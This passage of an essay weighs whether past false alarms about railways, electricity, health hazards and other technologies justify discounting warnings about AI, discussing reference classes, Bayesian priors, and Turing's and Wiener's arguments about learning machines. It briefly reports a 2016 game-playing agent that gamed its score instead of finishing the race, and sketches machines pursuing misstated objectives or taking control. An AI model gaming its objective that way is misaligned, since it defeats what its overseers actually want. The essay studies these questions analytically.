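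Electricity produced local fears too, and some were justified. New Yorkers demanded that companies bury their overhead wires after a series of deaths. One of the dead was John Feeks, a lineman electrocuted in public view by what should have been a low-voltage telegraph line. During the contest between electrical systems in the 1880s and 1890s, Thomas Edison campaigned against alternating current, which his rival George Westinghouse was selling. He seems to have believed it was dangerous, but he also stood to gain if the public agreed.

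The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, did raise fears that it would end the world. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it, claiming it could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN, the laboratory that runs it, replied with a safety case that leading physicists endorsed. On civil nuclear power, the writer found that the public was more frightened than the scientists, and that there was no credible claim that power stations would end the world.

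The writer concludes that in some of these cases lay people feared the end of the world and experts did not, while in the others almost nobody feared it and people worried about smaller harms. A fifth case, the Millennium Bug, involved a real fault that programmers repaired. The writer thinks none of the five resembles the present warnings about AI.

The writer acknowledges that the search was informal and not exhaustive, and expected the result before starting. The writer checked electricity through keyword searches and a long exchange with the chatbot Claude, which could easily miss a pamphlet or a sermon. Two of the technologies came from an offhand remark by Guo, so showing that she was wrong about them doesn't answer a sceptic who chooses better examples. The writer sets nuclear weapons aside as a different story and doesn't mention the eminent mid-century writers on Mueller's list.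 The survey gives good reason to think Guo was wrong about trains and some reason to think she was wrong about electricity, but it can't show that no earlier experts feared anything comparable.

The collider is the most useful of these cases because the people who understood the machine best examined the fear and rejected it, which suggests a test for other technologies. When the writer first became worried about AI, they looked for a similar consensus that it was safe and couldn't find one. A commenter on Alexander's essay observes that in the past, the people making apocalyptic predictions about a technology mostly had nothing to do with it, while the people building it were dismissive, and that this pattern seems to have reversed with AI.

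That is a real difference from the collider, but the sceptics' argument can still apply to AI. Toynbee and Morgenthau were experts who shared the public's fear of war, and their forecasts failed. Edison knew electricity as well as anyone. A fear that experts share is unlikely to be a simple misunderstanding like the one CERN had to correct. It may still resemble the fear of nuclear war, where the danger was real and many confident predictions about it were wrong.

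### What defenders of the discount can answer

Russell's 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, drawn from one of his books, lists several arguments that he thinks hardly merit refutation. One is that machines have never killed millions of people, so by induction they never will. He is right that this doesn't follow. But the argument Mueller and ITIF make requires only "seldom", not "never", and past cases can support that even though each new case might be the exception. The halibut joke fails to rebut their argument for the same reason.

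Some of Alexander's commenters defend the argument on this basis. One proposes leaving out moral panics and counting only fears of new technologies. The commenter reasons that new technologies frighten people and that unfamiliar things are very hard to prove safe, so false alarms are the usual result. Others replied with cigarettes and cars, and one cited a World Health Organization figure of around seven million tobacco deaths a year. Those examples weaken the claim that technologies seldom do great harm, but they do much less to weaken the claim that warnings of the end of the world have failed, since neither cigarettes nor cars threatened to end the world.

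People who cite failed predictions can also be read as saying that experts can't foresee the future, whether the forecast is good or bad. Alexander's own examples of tobacco, lead and OxyContin then support his opponents, because nobody predicted those disasters. Only a long run of correct predictions would count on the other side. Alexander missed this reading, and it seems to explain why his opponents find his counterexamples irrelevant. But it supports less than they want, because if nobody can foresee the effects of a new technology, a confident forecast that AI will be harmless is no better than a confident forecast of doom.

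A third defence concerns ordinary readers. A skilled advocate can take them through a long chain of plausible steps to an alarming conclusion, and another can do the same for the opposite conclusion. At least one advocate has made a mistake, but the readers can't find it. They do know that many people have predicted the end of the world and that it hasn't ended, so the argument for the stranger conclusion is more likely to contain the mistake. This policy is hard to fault for people with no time to study the subject, but the defence doesn't apply to people who have the time, including those who write policy for everyone else.

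*Contra Scott Alexander on AI Safety Arguments*, a video reply by Malcolm and Simone Collins, compares accurate doomsday predictions with inaccurate ones to find what separates them, and concludes that fears of AI may be misplaced. This is the right kind of comparison because it includes warnings that came true. One sign of a legitimate concern, in their view, is that people can act on it. That may help decide which worries deserve attention, but it is a doubtful test of whether a worry is true, since a danger can be real before anyone knows what to do about it.

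Ignorance is a poor explanation for concerns about AI, because some of the people who raised them knew the subject well. In his 2019 article, Russell quotes Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, who attributed the alarm to ignorance. Etzioni said that people have been scared at the rise of every new technology, and that when they don't know what it will do, their fearful minds fill in the details. Russell responds with a list of well-informed people who had raised concerns, including Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky, though their expertise doesn't make the concerns correct.

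The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" would eliminate any serious risks from AI. Russell replies that a culture of safety, when it works, consists of people who point out possible failures and find ways to prevent them. If he is right, people who gave warnings helped produce the good record that sceptics rely on, and a society that ignored warnings because of that record would have less reason to expect it to continue.

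### A starting point that evidence can move

The commenter who wanted to count only technologies added that the record of failed warnings should set the starting probability before anyone examines AI in particular, but that it doesn't justify ignoring what they then find. This intermediate view is close to Hanson's demand for concrete reasons.

The table uses Bayes' rule to show the likelihood ratio that the specific evidence about AI, taken as a whole, would need to raise various starting probabilities to 10 per cent or 50 per cent.

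| Starting probability | Ratio needed to reach 10% | Ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 111 | 999 |
| 1% | 11 | 99 |
| 3% | 3.6 | 32 |
| 5% | 2.1 | 19 |

Someone who starts with a 3 per cent probability that AI is catastrophically dangerous would need evidence about four times as likely if it is dangerous as if it is not to get near Hubinger's estimate. Someone who starts at 0.1 per cent would need evidence more than a hundred times as likely. Evidence ten times as likely if AI is safe would lower a 3 per cent estimate to about 0.3 per cent.

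A warning alone probably can't provide a ratio of four if people also warn about most safe technologies. A good argument about mechanism may be weaker evidence than its author thinks, because clever people can produce good arguments for false conclusions. Observations of AI systems could be stronger evidence. The ratio could be large if researchers saw a step in a proposed mechanism happen, and that step would be rare in systems that were going to turn out safe.

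If people who discount the warnings accepted this argument, they could no longer treat "people have said this before" as the end of the discussion, or take it as settled that the warnings are wrong, as Lewis does. They would have to read the case for danger and say which step fails. They would also have to say which past warnings they are counting and why those resemble AI, and accept that the warnings about coffee and railway madness add very little to their case.

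People who give the warnings would have to accept a low initial probability and provide the evidence to raise it. Their sincerity and alarm would count for little as evidence, as would stories about experts who wrongly said something was impossible. Pointing out how much is at stake could justify more caution about a 1 per cent chance of extinction, but it would not raise the probability above 1 per cent.

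Some people who object to discounting AI warnings reject the comparison with past technologies altogether. One of Alexander's commenters argues that AI should be compared instead to the arrival of a species more intelligent than those already there. Other animals fared badly when humans arrived, and a second commenter asks what became of the Neanderthals. A starting estimate based on that class would be far above 3 per cent. But putting AI in it assumes that AI systems will pursue aims of their own and compete with people for resources, which is much of what the sceptics dispute. Sceptics who class AI with bicycles and cameras assume the opposite. Choosing a class therefore can't settle the dispute, and the choice has to rest on whether the earlier cases and the present one involve the same mechanism.

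## Whether earlier writers warned of the same danger

People who warn about AI often reply that earlier generations feared a different danger. That is plainly true of railway madness and "bicycle face", but it is harder to argue about some mid-twentieth-century writers who thought technology had advanced beyond human understanding or control. Two of them, the mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, were writing about machines that learn.

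### Four critics of technological society

Günther Anders, a German philosopher, argued in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956) that people could now make things whose effects they could not imagine. They could build a bomb that kills hundreds of thousands, but could picture or mourn only a few deaths, and he expected this gap to let them use such weapons. His argument would be weaker if leaders did picture the result and drew back, and there is some evidence that Ronald Reagan did. He wrote in his diary in 1983 that a television film about nuclear war had left him greatly depressed, and four years later he signed a treaty abolishing a class of missiles. The weapons remain, so the danger Anders described has not passed. Anders also said that the nuclear age would be the last age however long it lasted, because nobody can unlearn how to make the bomb, a claim that no number of peaceful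 years could refute.

In *La Technique* (1954), translated as *The Technological Society*, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul warned about "technique", by which he meant every method that people adopt because it is efficient, including methods of administration, advertising and policing. Machines were not his main concern. He thought that technique covered the whole of life for the first time. In his account, once a more efficient method exists, people feel bound to adopt it, and when it causes trouble they look for another technique to fix it, so nobody chooses the overall direction. Ellul said he would be proved wrong if people became aware of the threat and deliberately changed course, but he didn't say how much change would be enough. This makes the warning untestable as he stated it. For example, armies gave up poison gas for most of the Second World War, but a follower of Ellul could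 answer that gas wasn't very efficient.

People who warn about a technology are usually pictured as calling the danger unprecedented, but Lewis Mumford, an American historian of technology, thought the danger he described was ancient. In *The Myth of the Machine* (two volumes, 1967 and 1970), he traced what he called the megamachine, a vast organisation with human beings as its parts, back to the builders of the pyramids. He thought only its equipment was new, above all nuclear weapons and computers, and he feared that central powers would use it to reduce people to obedient components. He also thought people could walk away from the system whenever they chose. The growth of electronic surveillance supports his warning, while the spread of cheap personal computers and the collapse of the Soviet Union, one of his two modern examples, count against it. Events have partly borne him out, but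 some evidence would nearly always support a warning this broad.

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, wrote in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that older systems of ethics dealt with actions whose effects were nearby and brief, while modern technology affects the whole planet and generations not yet born. He worried less about war than about the slow side effects of technology that works as intended. Climate change fits this description. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the layer has begun to recover, so foresight does not always come too late. Jonas's best-known advice was to give a forecast of disaster more weight than a hopeful one when the stakes are high enough. That is a rule for making decisions, so events can't show it to be true or false. He also anticipated the present dispute, saying it would be unjust to mock alarmists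 when things turned out well, because they warned in order to prevent the harm.

### Turing and Wiener on machines that learn

Turing described his views on the future of computers in two radio talks in 1951. One was part of a BBC series in which five British computer pioneers explained their work. Newspapers had been calling the machines "electronic brains". *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) reports that listeners heard repeated reassurances that the work was not leading to such brains. Douglas Hartree of Cambridge told them that the machine carries out its instructions "literally and blindly and without thinking". He relied on a remark by Ada Lovelace, the 19th-century mathematician, that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do.

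Max Newman of Manchester was less sure. He pointed out that a fairly short program could produce operations so complex that its author couldn't predict them. Turing went further and rejected Lovelace's remark, or what people usually took it to mean. He agreed that a machine does only what people order it to do, but said that they may not know the consequences of their orders.

In his other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing sketched how a machine might come to think. It would begin fairly simple and keep a record of everything said to it and every move it made in games. When it faced a choice, it would look up which choices had turned out well in similar situations. A schoolmaster who knew nothing of its inner workings would train it with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. Turing thought that once this method had started, machines would probably soon outstrip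 human powers. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

Whether Turing meant this as a warning is disputed. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* describes his response to fears about AI as gentle mockery with a serious edge, and him as almost welcoming the lesson in humility. Jack Copeland, who edited his papers, called the passage comic-strip stuff in 2004. On the BBC, Turing said that people would feel greatly humbled as a species even if they kept the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. He said the danger, if it came at all, would come within the next thousand years, and called it "remote but not astronomically remote". His tone doesn't affect whether the forecast is correct, but he is an odd example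 of an alarmist, given that tone and that he didn't ask anyone to stop.

Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, certainly meant to warn. He addressed *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) to his fellow scientists in the journal *Science*. Like Turing, he began by rejecting the idea that machines can produce only what people have put into them. He also explicitly claimed that the newest machines were different. He said the machines of Butler's day had only power, while the newest had some degree of thinking and communication, so people could no longer rely on assumptions that had seemed obvious a generation earlier.

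His evidence was a program that played checkers (draughts). It stopped from time to time to review past games, and adjusted how much weight it gave to such things as captured pieces and mobility. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such machines could beat the person who had programmed them. They were still clumsy in the endgame, and Wiener expected the human brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time. The argument he built on this example has four steps:

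1. A machine that learns works out strategies its designer did not choose and may not understand.
2. People could probably understand its behaviour eventually, but perhaps not until long after the machine has finished its task.
3. Stopping a machine takes information as well as a switch. Wiener compares people in this position to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they get no sense of where their limbs are.
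4. If the purpose given to the machine describes only part of what people want, a fast machine may therefore do irreversible damage before anyone knows that they should intervene.

Wiener gives the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner could go bankrupt, with an enormous stock of unsaleable bottles, before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener's more serious example is nuclear war. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity. The machine would have to train on war games, and if the rules of victory didn't match what the country wanted, it could win on points even though the country did not survive.

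Hartree reassured listeners by saying that a computer follows its orders literally, but Wiener treats literal obedience as the source of the danger. He compares such machines to the magic talisman in W.W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*. A man wishes on it for £200 and gets the money as compensation for his son's death.

Later events support parts of this mechanism, but only on a small scale, far short of a catastrophe for civilisation. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to score points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. This closely resembles Wiener's example of a victory on points. In 2012 the American firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes because of faulty trading software. The software did not learn, so the case supports only Wiener's point about speed.

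| Writer | What was new | How harm would come | What would count against it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anders, 1956 | People can make what they cannot imagine | They use nuclear weapons without grasping the result | Leaders foresee the result and give up the weapons | Pending |
| Ellul, 1954 | Efficient methods govern the whole of life | Each efficient method displaces the alternatives and nobody steers | Societies regularly refuse efficient methods | Untestable as stated |
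| Mumford, 1967–70 | Nuclear weapons and computers in an ancient form of organisation | Central powers turn people into components | Centralised systems break up and people leave them freely | Partly borne out |
| Jonas, 1979 | Human action affects the whole planet and distant generations | Side effects of successful technology build up | People foresee such effects and reverse them in time | Partly borne out |
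| Turing, 1951 | Machines can learn from experience | Machines surpass human intelligence and take control | Learning machines stall below human level, or surpass it and stay under control | Pending |
| Wiener, 1960 | Machines learn and act faster than their makers can follow | A fast machine pursues a wrongly stated purpose | People can follow and stop such machines in time, or the errors in purpose do little harm | Mechanism partly borne out, catastrophe pending |

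No row is marked "failed", partly because these writers seldom gave dates. Stanley Baldwin tied his forecast about bombers to the next war, so its failure was clear. Avoiding failure by making an untestable warning shows no skill, so Ellul's row gives no reason to trust people who warn about technology.

### Two meanings of autonomous technology

Writers on technology use the word "autonomous" in two senses that are easy to confuse. In Ellul's sense, a society's technology is autonomous if its methods keep developing in a direction that no person or institution chose or can change, even if every machine in it works perfectly. In Wiener's sense, a machine is autonomous if it pursues an objective in ways its makers did not intend and cannot correct in time.

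The owner of Wiener's bottle factory has full authority to stop the machine and no rival pressing him to keep it running, but he still goes bankrupt because he finds out too late. Suppose instead that a hundred owners all understand their machines perfectly and can switch them off whenever they like. Each knows that the market has more than enough bottles, but they all keep going because anyone who slows down will lose customers to the other 99. Ellul's description fits these owners. They need an agreement or a law, because a better account of the purpose given to each machine would not help them.

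Some current warnings about AI have the social form, such as the warning that competition is pushing companies to build AI faster than any of them thinks wise. Their situation is similar to that of the hundred owners. Other warnings have Wiener's form, including Stuart Russell's argument that a machine given an incomplete objective will drive whatever the objective leaves out to extreme values. The gravest warnings usually combine the two, with competition explaining why people would build a dangerous machine and a mistaken objective explaining why it would harm them.

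Wiener is therefore a much better predecessor than Ellul for a sceptic to cite against Russell. Even if Ellul's forecast had failed completely, that would be very weak evidence about whether engineers can give a machine the right objective. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, notes a "strong overlap" between passages of Wiener's article and the site's own discussions of AI risk. Turing's warning involves machines more intelligent than people. Wiener's doesn't depend on them, because he thought a machine less intelligent than its owner could still be dangerous if it was faster.

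The claim that earlier generations feared something else is therefore wrong about these two writers. PauseAI, a group campaigning for a halt to AI development, has in effect conceded this by displaying quotations from Samuel Butler and from I.J. Good, a codebreaker who worked with Turing in the war. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Anyone who cites these men as forerunners also has to include their warnings in the record of past warnings about technology.

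Acknowledging earlier warnings such as Wiener's partly helps people who worry about AI now. One of Philip Ball's explanations for the alarm is that it advertises the AI industry's products, but that can't explain Wiener's argument, which he published before there was an AI industry to speak of. But a sceptic can say that people have been making the case for an entirely new danger for more than 60 years, and that Wiener also said the machines of his day made past assumptions useless.

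### Failed or early

Wiener and Turing did make some forecasts with dates. According to a Cold War news report reposted on the blog Afflictor, Wiener roughly estimated that the "robot factories" that would take over routine production would need "10 or 20 years to come into their own". If the report is accurate, he was badly wrong, since people still do a great deal of routine factory work. In the 1960 article he reported, without endorsing it, his friends' view that machines would play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years. The chess computer Belle earned a master's rating 23 years later, in 1983.

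Turing told BBC listeners that by the end of the century it would probably be possible to program a machine whose typed answers would be hard to tell from a man's. Nobody had done it by 2000. In January 1952 he gave a date closer to 2050. Chatbots that can often pass for human in a short typed conversation arrived between those two dates.

These forecasts were about what machines would be able to do, but Wiener gave no date for the danger itself. He said that the catastrophe Butler foresaw comes nearer as machines become more efficient and operate "at a higher and higher psychological level". Because this kind of warning depends on how capable machines are, decades of safety with much weaker machines are no evidence against it.

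The defence that a failed warning was merely early is acceptable only if the author stated the condition for the danger in advance, other people can check whether it has been met, and nobody changes it afterwards. Otherwise, as sceptics may object, any failed prophet could use it. Paul Ehrlich's warning about famine fails this test because he said the famines would come in the 1970s. Wiener passes most of it, since he said the danger would come from machines that learn, act too fast for people to follow, and have an incomplete purpose. For most of the years since 1960, few machines with the power to do great harm met all three conditions. But he was vague about how capable the machines would have to be, so his defenders could keep saying that the conditions have not yet been met.

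So neither warning has failed or come true. How to judge them as AI systems become more capable depends on the shorter record of warnings about AI. An early warning can still have been poor advice. A government that had banned learning machines in 1960 because of Wiener's article would have given up decades of benefits for protection it probably didn't yet need.

### The reference class problem

If the record includes Wiener's warning as well as Baldwin's and the doctors' warnings about railways, anyone using it to estimate the danger from AI has to decide which warnings should count. This is the reference class problem that Hájek describes. A simpler case is a man of 50 who smokes and runs marathons. Suppose 80 per cent of 50-year-old smokers and 95 per cent of 50-year-old marathon runners live to 70. He belongs to both groups, and there is no more reason to use one figure than the other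 as his chance of reaching 70.

Hájek separates two easily confused questions. The first is what the man's probability of survival really is. Hájek thinks this question goes away once people accept that a probability is always relative to something. The chance is 80 per cent given that he smokes and 95 per cent given that he runs marathons, and both statements are true without conflicting. The second is which figure the man should use when he buys a pension, and Hájek concedes that this question remains.

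Treating probability as a person's degree of belief doesn't solve the reference class problem. Hájek argues that such theories avoid the problem only by giving no guidance, since they require nothing more than that a person's beliefs be consistent with each other. Someone who puts the chance of AI ending civilisation at 0.01 per cent and someone who puts it at 60 per cent can both meet that requirement.

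With enough data, the reference class problem can be reduced in practice. An insurer with records of a million people can sort them by smoking, exercise, age and income, and see which groupings predict deaths accurately. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem efficiently when people make many predictions at once, but that they can't solve it for an individual case. Whether AI will escape human control is a question about an individual case.

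### Four nested classes

A rough tally of the cases that sceptics and their critics cite comes to 18, counting each technology once however many people warned about it. Nine are the panics in Dossier, which range from writing to the internet with social media. The sceptics' judgement that those fears were mistaken is accepted here for the sake of argument. Railways, electricity, recorded sound and film add four more, and the Millennium Bug, the Large Hadron Collider, bombers, nuclear weapons and learning machines add the last five.

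Only the last five technologies made people fear the end of civilisation, or something close to it. In two of those cases, the gravest warnings came from people who had helped create the technology: Leo Szilard on nuclear weapons, and Turing and Wiener on learning machines. Only the warnings about learning machines concerned machines acting against their makers' purpose.

| Class | Cases | Feared harm has not come | Warning shown to be wrong |
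|---|---|---|---|
| All fears of a new technology | 18 | 17 (94%) | 14 (78%) |
| Warnings of civilisational ruin | 5 | 5 (100%) | 2 (40%) |
| Such warnings from a technology's own builders | 2 | 2 (100%) | 0 |
| Builders' warnings of machines acting against their purpose | 1 | 1 (100%) | 0 |

Only the fear of electricity came partly true, because overhead wires killed people in New York. The last two columns differ because of three other cases. Programmers averted at least some of the harm from the Millennium Bug, and the warnings about nuclear weapons and learning machines are still pending. A sceptic who counts every harm that has not come will find a failure rate close to 100 per cent in every class, but counting only the warnings shown to be wrong in the same 18 cases gives a rate that falls from 78 per cent to zero across the classes.

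The zero is no stronger as evidence than the 100 per cent, because it comes from only two unresolved cases among builders' warnings and one in the narrowest class. If a hit means the ruin of civilisation, no class contains a hit, and Laplace's rule of succession gives the next warning a chance of 1 in 20 in the widest class, 1 in 7 for warnings of ruin, 1 in 4 for builders' warnings, and 1 in 3 for the narrowest class. The estimate rises from 5 per cent to 33 per cent only because the classes get smaller. A historian could fairly leave out the unresolved cases too, which would empty the two narrowest classes and return the rule to its starting assumption of 1 in 2.

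The results also depend on small decisions about which cases to include. If we counted warners instead of technologies, the narrowest class would include at least Turing and Wiener, and also Good if his work with Turing makes him a builder. If the warner didn't have to be a builder, the class might also include Butler. Taylor and Dorin report that his letter "Darwin Among the Machines" appeared in a New Zealand newspaper on 13 June 1863. But Butler wrote that people were becoming more subservient to machines day by day, which is closer to Ellul's social system than to Wiener's bottle factory.

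Builders who gave no warning matter too. Most of the speakers in the BBC series were reassuring or only described what their machines did. Classing Turing with "warnings by builders" leaves out Hartree, who knew computers well and thought there was nothing to fear from a machine that couldn't think for itself. A class of everything builders said about the dangers of their own technology would be much larger and would include many reassurances, some of them probably wrong.

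### Rules for choosing a class

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed the best-known rule for choosing a reference class, which is to use the narrowest one for which reliable statistics exist. These two requirements conflict here. The narrowest class contains only the case in dispute, while the only class with anything close to enough cases for statistics includes bicycles and Kodak cameras. The rule is less neutral than it sounds because someone has to decide how many cases are enough. Requiring ten would mean using all fears of new technology, while requiring five would mean using only warnings of ruin.

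Classes can also overlap without either containing the other, as smokers and marathon runners do. AI warnings belong to two such classes, warnings from people who build the technology and warnings from people whose companies may gain if the public believes their products are immensely powerful. The first class might have a good record and the second a bad one. Reichenbach advised collecting data on the overlap, which for a smoker who runs marathons means data on other smokers who run marathons. Hardly any past warnings were both builders' warnings and self-interested ones, but Thomas Edison's warning against alternating current was, since he was selling direct current.

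Another possible rule is to use the broadest class whose members don't differ in any relevant way. If builders' warnings come true no more often than other people's, for example, the two groups belong in one class. This rule is better in principle because evidence could settle which class to use. But two pending cases can't show whether builders' warnings come true more often, so people would fall back on their own opinion of what is relevant. A sceptic who thinks alarm is mostly a matter of temperament would class Wiener with opponents of the bicycle, which would seem badly wrong to someone who finds his mechanism convincing.

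Averaging over all the classes replaces the choice of a class with a choice of weights, and nobody has a way of showing that one set of weights is right. The four estimates from Laplace's rule average about 19 per cent with equal weights, but about 8 per cent if the widest class gets 85 per cent of the weight and the others get 5 per cent each.

Any rule for choosing a reference class seems to depend on some prior opinion about what makes technologies dangerous, but some choices are still better than others. People can at least name the class and its defining features before they look at how its members turned out, and then accept whatever rate they find. They can define the class by mechanism rather than by the age of the warning or the fame of the person who gave it. They can also apply the same standard when the answer is unwelcome. Someone who refuses to compare AI with the bicycle because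 the mechanisms differ should be just as strict about comparing AI with the arrival of humans among other animals, because humans evolved with aims of their own and nobody tried to design those aims.

No member of a class defined by Wiener's mechanism has a known outcome, at least on the scale of civilisation. Someone who chooses that class can't get a starting probability, high or low, from old warnings. The obvious alternative is the general record of technologies, but ITIF's handful of general-purpose technologies is also a choice of reference class, and including nuclear weapons in it would change the estimated chance of catastrophe.

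## How often past warnings were wrong, and who kept the record

The 18 technologies in that rough tally came from sceptics and their critics, who chose examples to suit their arguments. A better count would start with warnings collected without regard to how they turned out, and the closest thing to it concerns public health. In 1977 Edward Lawless published *Technology and Social Shock*, a set of more than 40 case studies that he and his team intended as a representative sample of the technical alarms then in the news. The sociologist Allan Mazur later checked which of those alarms had been right in *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2010, first published in 2004).

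Mazur excluded cases that involved no serious threat to human health, such as a dispute over whether an antique statue was genuine. That left 31 warnings from 1948 to 1971, including warnings about thalidomide, asbestos, the insecticide DDT, fluoride in drinking water, birth control pills, radiation from faulty televisions, and the X-ray machines that shoe shops used to check fit. According to a review of the book, Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he judged 18 of them valid and 13, or 42 per cent, false. The percentage is rough because there are so few cases. If the 31 were a random sample of such warnings, the share of false ones could plausibly be from about 26 to 59 per cent.

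Mazur generally judged warnings by the current position of bodies such as the US National Academy of Sciences, not by his own opinion. He did so even when some experts dissented, because anyone who searches long enough can find an expert to defend almost any warning. Where the evidence couldn't settle a case, he followed the regulators. For instance, nobody knows whether very low doses of X-rays do harm, but regulators agree that people should avoid needless exposure, so he counted the warning as valid. If he had used a stricter standard and called it unresolved, he would have counted slightly fewer true warnings.

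Some of the warnings also described harm that had already begun. Thalidomide had already deformed babies when the public heard the warning, and the smog in Donora, Pennsylvania, killed about 20 people in 1948. Such warnings are easier to get right than forecasts, so a collection of only forecasts would probably have a worse record.

### What the true warnings had in common

Mazur mainly wanted to find early signs that could separate true warnings from false ones. The clearest sign was the source. Warnings that reached the press from scientists working in a conventional way at an orthodox institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates, so the officials and advocates must have been right less than half the time. Warnings that appeared in isolation were also true more often than those that appeared when the news was already full of other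 health threats.

In these 31 cases, warnings that journalists or their sources had pushed unusually hard were no more or less likely to be valid than warnings with routine coverage. This counts against one version of the argument from origins, since Grady and Castro's "tech panic cycle" treats amplification by the press as a sign of panic.

The finding about scientists helps people who warn about AI less than they might hope, because Mazur gave credit to research done at a recognised institution and reported in a recognised publication, usually after peer review, rather than to scientists' opinions. A resignation post such as Jacob Coxon's would not qualify, and neither would an open letter, even one signed by many professors.

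His signs are also only tendencies. Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* (1962) warned about DDT, had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist and a citizen. As Resources points out, her warning wasn't isolated either, because her readers remembered a false alarm about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about thalidomide. By both signs her warning seemed unlikely to be right, but she was right about the damage to wildlife.

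### Four cases in 88

Critics of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious danger before they have proof of it, say that it leads to needless rules. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) gathered 88 supposed examples and accepted only four as real. Hansen and Tickner described the work more fully in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, part of a 2013 report from the European Environment Agency. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks.

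To count as a "regulatory false positive", a case had to meet two conditions:

1. Regulators suspected that an activity was dangerous and took measures to reduce the danger.
2. Later evidence gives at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the activity did not pose the danger they had suspected.

The other 84 cases failed for different reasons. A count of the full list gives these totals:

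| Category | Meaning | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | People faced a genuine hazard | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer | 28 |
| "The jury is still out" | Evidence is uncertain or in dispute | Mobile phones | 32 |
| Unregulated alarm | Regulators took no action | Coffee and pancreatic cancer | 11 |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | The critic ignored other harms from the same source | Nuclear power | 7 |
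| Risk-risk trade-off | Reducing one danger could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat | 6 |
| False positive | Both conditions are met | Saccharin | 4 |

The four accepted cases were saccharin, which the United States required to carry a cancer label; food irradiation, which American regulators were slow to allow; the extra maize planted in 1971 against a crop disease that did less damage than expected; and the 1976 swine flu vaccinations. Only the saccharin and irradiation cases involved warnings about a technology.

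The swine flu case shows how hard it can be to call a warning wrong. In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. A major epidemic had followed every previous new strain, and two theories about the timing of epidemics also suggested that one was due. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped after 40 million vaccinations because of a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease.

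Hansen and Tickner still think Ford's decision was not obviously wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. There was some contrary evidence at the time, since British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers and only four developed even minor symptoms. But a forecaster who gave an epidemic a one in five chance would not have been mistaken just because none came. The warning may therefore have been reasonable even though the vaccinations turned out to be unnecessary.

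Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the researchers labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. He says they sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, and treated statistical associations, some of them ambiguous, as proven causes. Anyone who does this will find few false positives, even if there are many. The researchers' list gives his objection some support, because it includes the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate among the real risks, although the US Food and Drug Administration regards it as generally safe.

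The second condition is also very demanding, because it is hard to prove that something is harmless. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category for things that probably don't cause cancer. Other researchers would have been readier to call a warning false. Mazur says flatly that silicone breast implants do not cause degenerative disease, but Hansen and Tickner consider the question unsettled. Seven entries on their list cite Mazur's book, and they accepted none of the seven as a false positive.

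Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that such judgements are partly subjective and that other researchers might classify the cases differently. New evidence has also appeared on some of the open cases since they wrote. In 2024 a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer, which makes that alarm look more like a false one.

### Why four in 88 is not a false-alarm rate

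Each of the 88 cases was on the list because a critic had already called it a mistake, so four in 88 measures how often such accusations hold up under a strict test, not how often all warnings are wrong. Similarly, if 88 students appealed against their exam marks and the examiners accepted four of the appeals, that wouldn't show how many of the thousands of papers the examiners had marked wrongly.

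The first condition also removes many false alarms by definition. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). Large studies found no such link, and ten of the paper's authors later withdrew their support for it. Fewer British parents had their children vaccinated in the meantime. This false alarm did harm, but it counts as an unregulated alarm and not as a false positive because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine throughout. The same rule excludes warnings about coffee. Not all 11 unregulated alarms were false, since one concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

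The share of false warnings depends heavily on what counts as false. Among the cases that the researchers considered settled, 28 were real and four were false, or one in eight. If all 11 unregulated alarms were false too, the share would be 15 in 43, or 35 per cent. If every undecided case also proved false, it would be 47 in 75, or 63 per cent. Even that figure would cover only warnings that critics had singled out, and critics presumably try to pick weak ones.

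By Hansen and colleagues' count, 28 entries on the list of supposed false alarms, nearly a third, were real dangers, including acid rain, global warming and the destruction of the ozone layer. If Cox is right that half of those 28 shouldn't count as real dangers, 14 would remain. Hansen and colleagues conclude that worries about false positives are not a reasonable argument against precaution. Their numbers can't support so broad a claim, but they give much better support to a warning about lists of false alarms.

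### From health hazards to the end of civilisation

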